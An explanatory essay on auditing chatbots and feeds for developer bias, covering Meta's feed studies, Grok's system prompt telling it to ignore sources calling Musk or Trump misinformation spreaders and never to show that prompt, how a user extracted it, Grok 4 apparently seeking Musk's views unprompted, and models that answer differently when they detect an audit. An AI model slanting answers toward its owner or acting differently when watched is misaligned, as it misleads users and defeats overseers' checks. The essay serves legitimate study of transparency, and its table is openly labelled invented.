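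In the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls the Meta-backed study good science but warns against reading too much into it. The study counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, so it measured exposure to known offenders. The experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a user saw each day, from a feed that the emergency measures had already cleaned up.

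The results may also be out of date. The finding that exposure to falsehoods is "rare" describes Facebook in 2020, even if a user reads it today. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in April 2025, and the study acknowledges that exposure could rise considerably.

### Grok's instruction to ignore its owner's critics

The Meta studies concern a feed's effect on politics. In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was a much more direct example of a system filtering information about its owner. Elon Musk owned both xAI and X, the social network where many people use Grok.

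According to eWeek, a user asked Grok who was the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and told it to print all its instructions. One instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the screenshots to the user Wyatt Walls, who also got Grok to criticise both men despite the instruction.

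xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the system prompt without asking anyone, and said that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction once users complained. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes Babuschkin as saying that "the system is working as it should", because xAI had left the prompt open for people to see.

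Babuschkin had a point, since outsiders found the instruction and xAI reversed it within days. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the prompt also told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only to stop Grok from including the prompt in its answers by accident. Outsiders were also able to find the instruction because it was written in plain English, and they would have had no text to find if xAI had trained the same preference into the model.

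Two months later, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump when asked the same question, and instead said that the biggest spreader of misinformation was difficult to identify. Rewording the question didn't change the answer. The Decoder inferred that xAI had changed Grok deliberately. That is plausible, but the newer answer is also defensible, because there is no agreed way to rank X users by how much misinformation they spread. An outsider who sees only the two answers can't tell whether xAI was protecting Musk or making Grok more careful.

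### What a published prompt proves

In May 2025, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub after another unauthorised change had led Grok to make statements about violence against white South Africans. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) covers both events.

A published prompt shows what a company says it tells the model, but it doesn't prove that the company uses that prompt, or uses no other. In July 2025, xAI blamed antisemitic answers from Grok partly on a line in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend people. Willison couldn't find that line in the published history. He didn't accuse xAI of hiding it, but he recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever the real one changed, since copying it by hand clearly wasn't reliable.

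Users can compare the published prompt with what the chatbot prints when asked for its instructions. A chatbot may invent some of what it prints, but if ten people in separate conversations get the same unpublished sentence, that sentence is probably in the actual prompt. Finding no unpublished sentences is weaker evidence that the published prompt is complete, because the chatbot may not repeat every instruction it was given. An auditor with access to the company's servers could confirm which prompt was in use, but only for the day of the visit.

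Even a complete and accurate prompt can fail to show the cause of a bias. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, Willison thought Grok was most likely doing this without being told to. Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and it seemed to use his views as a guide to its own. Asking "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support" produced a more detailed answer that drew on a range of sources.

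xAI acknowledged the problem and added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, as The Decoder reports. So in February the prompt had contained the bias, and in July it contained the attempted cure. Someone who read only the earlier Grok 4 prompt might have found nothing wrong with it.

### Bias, old information or a mistake

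If a chatbot leaves out an incident that embarrassed its developer, the developer may have steered it away from the subject, the model may have finished training before the incident, or it may just have given a poor answer. The best way to tell these explanations apart is to see how it answers questions about other companies.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed its models' three breaches at the end of that month. A model trained only on text from before July should have no information about either, but it should be able to find both if it can search the web. Ordinary errors in a model's answers should affect all companies about equally and vary when someone repeats the question.

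A researcher could ask three chatbots about recent AI security incidents and record how often each one mentions these two. The third chatbot should come from a company involved in neither. These results are invented:

| Chatbot | Mentions OpenAI's incident | Mentions Anthropic's incident | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Anthropic's | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| The third company's | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

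OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots each favour their own maker by 20 points compared with a third chatbot. The third chatbot mentions OpenAI's incident, the attack on Hugging Face, 30 points more often than Anthropic's incident, which got less publicity. OpenAI's chatbot also mentions the attack more often, so it looks frank when judged alone, but its gap is smaller than the third chatbot's.

If each percentage came from 100 separate questions, chance could move that 20-point estimate by about 17 points either way. With 1,000 questions, the margin would fall to between five and six points. The published comparisons of Grok with other chatbots use far fewer answers, so they can help spot a possible bias but not measure its size.

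A consistent bias in this experiment still wouldn't prove intent. Grok 4 leaned towards its owner, apparently without being instructed to, and a model trained on many of its developer's publications might do the same. The effect on a user who wants to know about the incident is the same either way, but the remedy differs, because a company can remove an instruction in minutes but may need to retrain a model to correct a bias learned in training.

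### An accurate summary without the critics

A harder case is a chatbot that summarises its maker's system card correctly but mentions no outside criticism. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2's summary of its own card includes Anthropic's conclusion that the model falls short of the threshold for automated research, but leaves out METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Thezvi used that estimate to question the conclusion.

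If the user asked for a summary of the card, the chatbot has done its job. Summaries don't normally include replies to the original, and a chatbot that added criticism to every summary would soon become tiresome. But if the user asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, an answer based only on the card would be misleading, even if accurate.

In the second case, Anthropic would have shaped the answer indirectly, by selecting the contents of the card. The chatbot then passed that selection on in a more neutral-sounding voice. The most useful fix is a small disclosure by the chatbot that its information comes from the developer and that outsiders have disputed some of it. It should also treat rival developers' cards the same way. If Fable summarised OpenAI's card with three paragraphs of criticism and Anthropic's with none, users would have good reason to complain about both summaries.

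### What outsiders can check

Anyone can put the same question to several chatbots, as The Decoder did when it compared Grok's political answers with those of ChatGPT and Gemini. A disagreement shows which claims to check, but not which chatbot is right. Agreement can also be misleading, because the chatbots may all rely on the same press release.

Automated queries can show how answers change. If a university had asked Grok the same 200 questions every day in 2025, it could have dated the change that The Decoder noticed in April and seen whether answers about other people had changed too. But a company's terms may forbid automated accounts, and the version that programmers pay to use may have a different system prompt from the app's. A chatbot may also answer differently if it detects an audit, as some models do in safety tests. Feeds are harder to test this way because a fake account has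 no real friends and doesn't behave like a person.

Researchers can get around some of these problems by asking people to donate copies of their feeds or conversations. These show what real users saw, without the company choosing the sample. However, volunteers may differ from other users. In the experiment that removed reshared posts, only 1.3% of people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and those in the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user. Weighting the results can correct for some differences, but not for traits that nobody measured. Donated feeds also contain other people's posts, which raises privacy problems, and they leave out posts the platform didn't show.

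To study those, researchers need the platform's records. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms and search engines to study certain risks to society. Bagchi and colleagues think this law and a similar proposal in the United States could make independent audits possible if governments enforce them properly. Companies can still dispute requests on grounds such as security and trade secrets, and a right that covers large platforms may not cover every chatbot. Wagner would also like legal protection for researchers at these companies so they could speak more openly about what data exists. With that protection, they might have helped an academic who asked Meta the wrong question about network data find the right one.

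To avoid the problem with the 2020 experiments, researchers needed both access to data and knowledge that the feed had changed. Bagchi and colleagues therefore want platforms to consistently disclose major changes to their algorithms. A dated public log would have let readers in 2023 see that the control group's feed was unusual. The company would still write the log, so someone would have to check it periodically against the feeds that users received.
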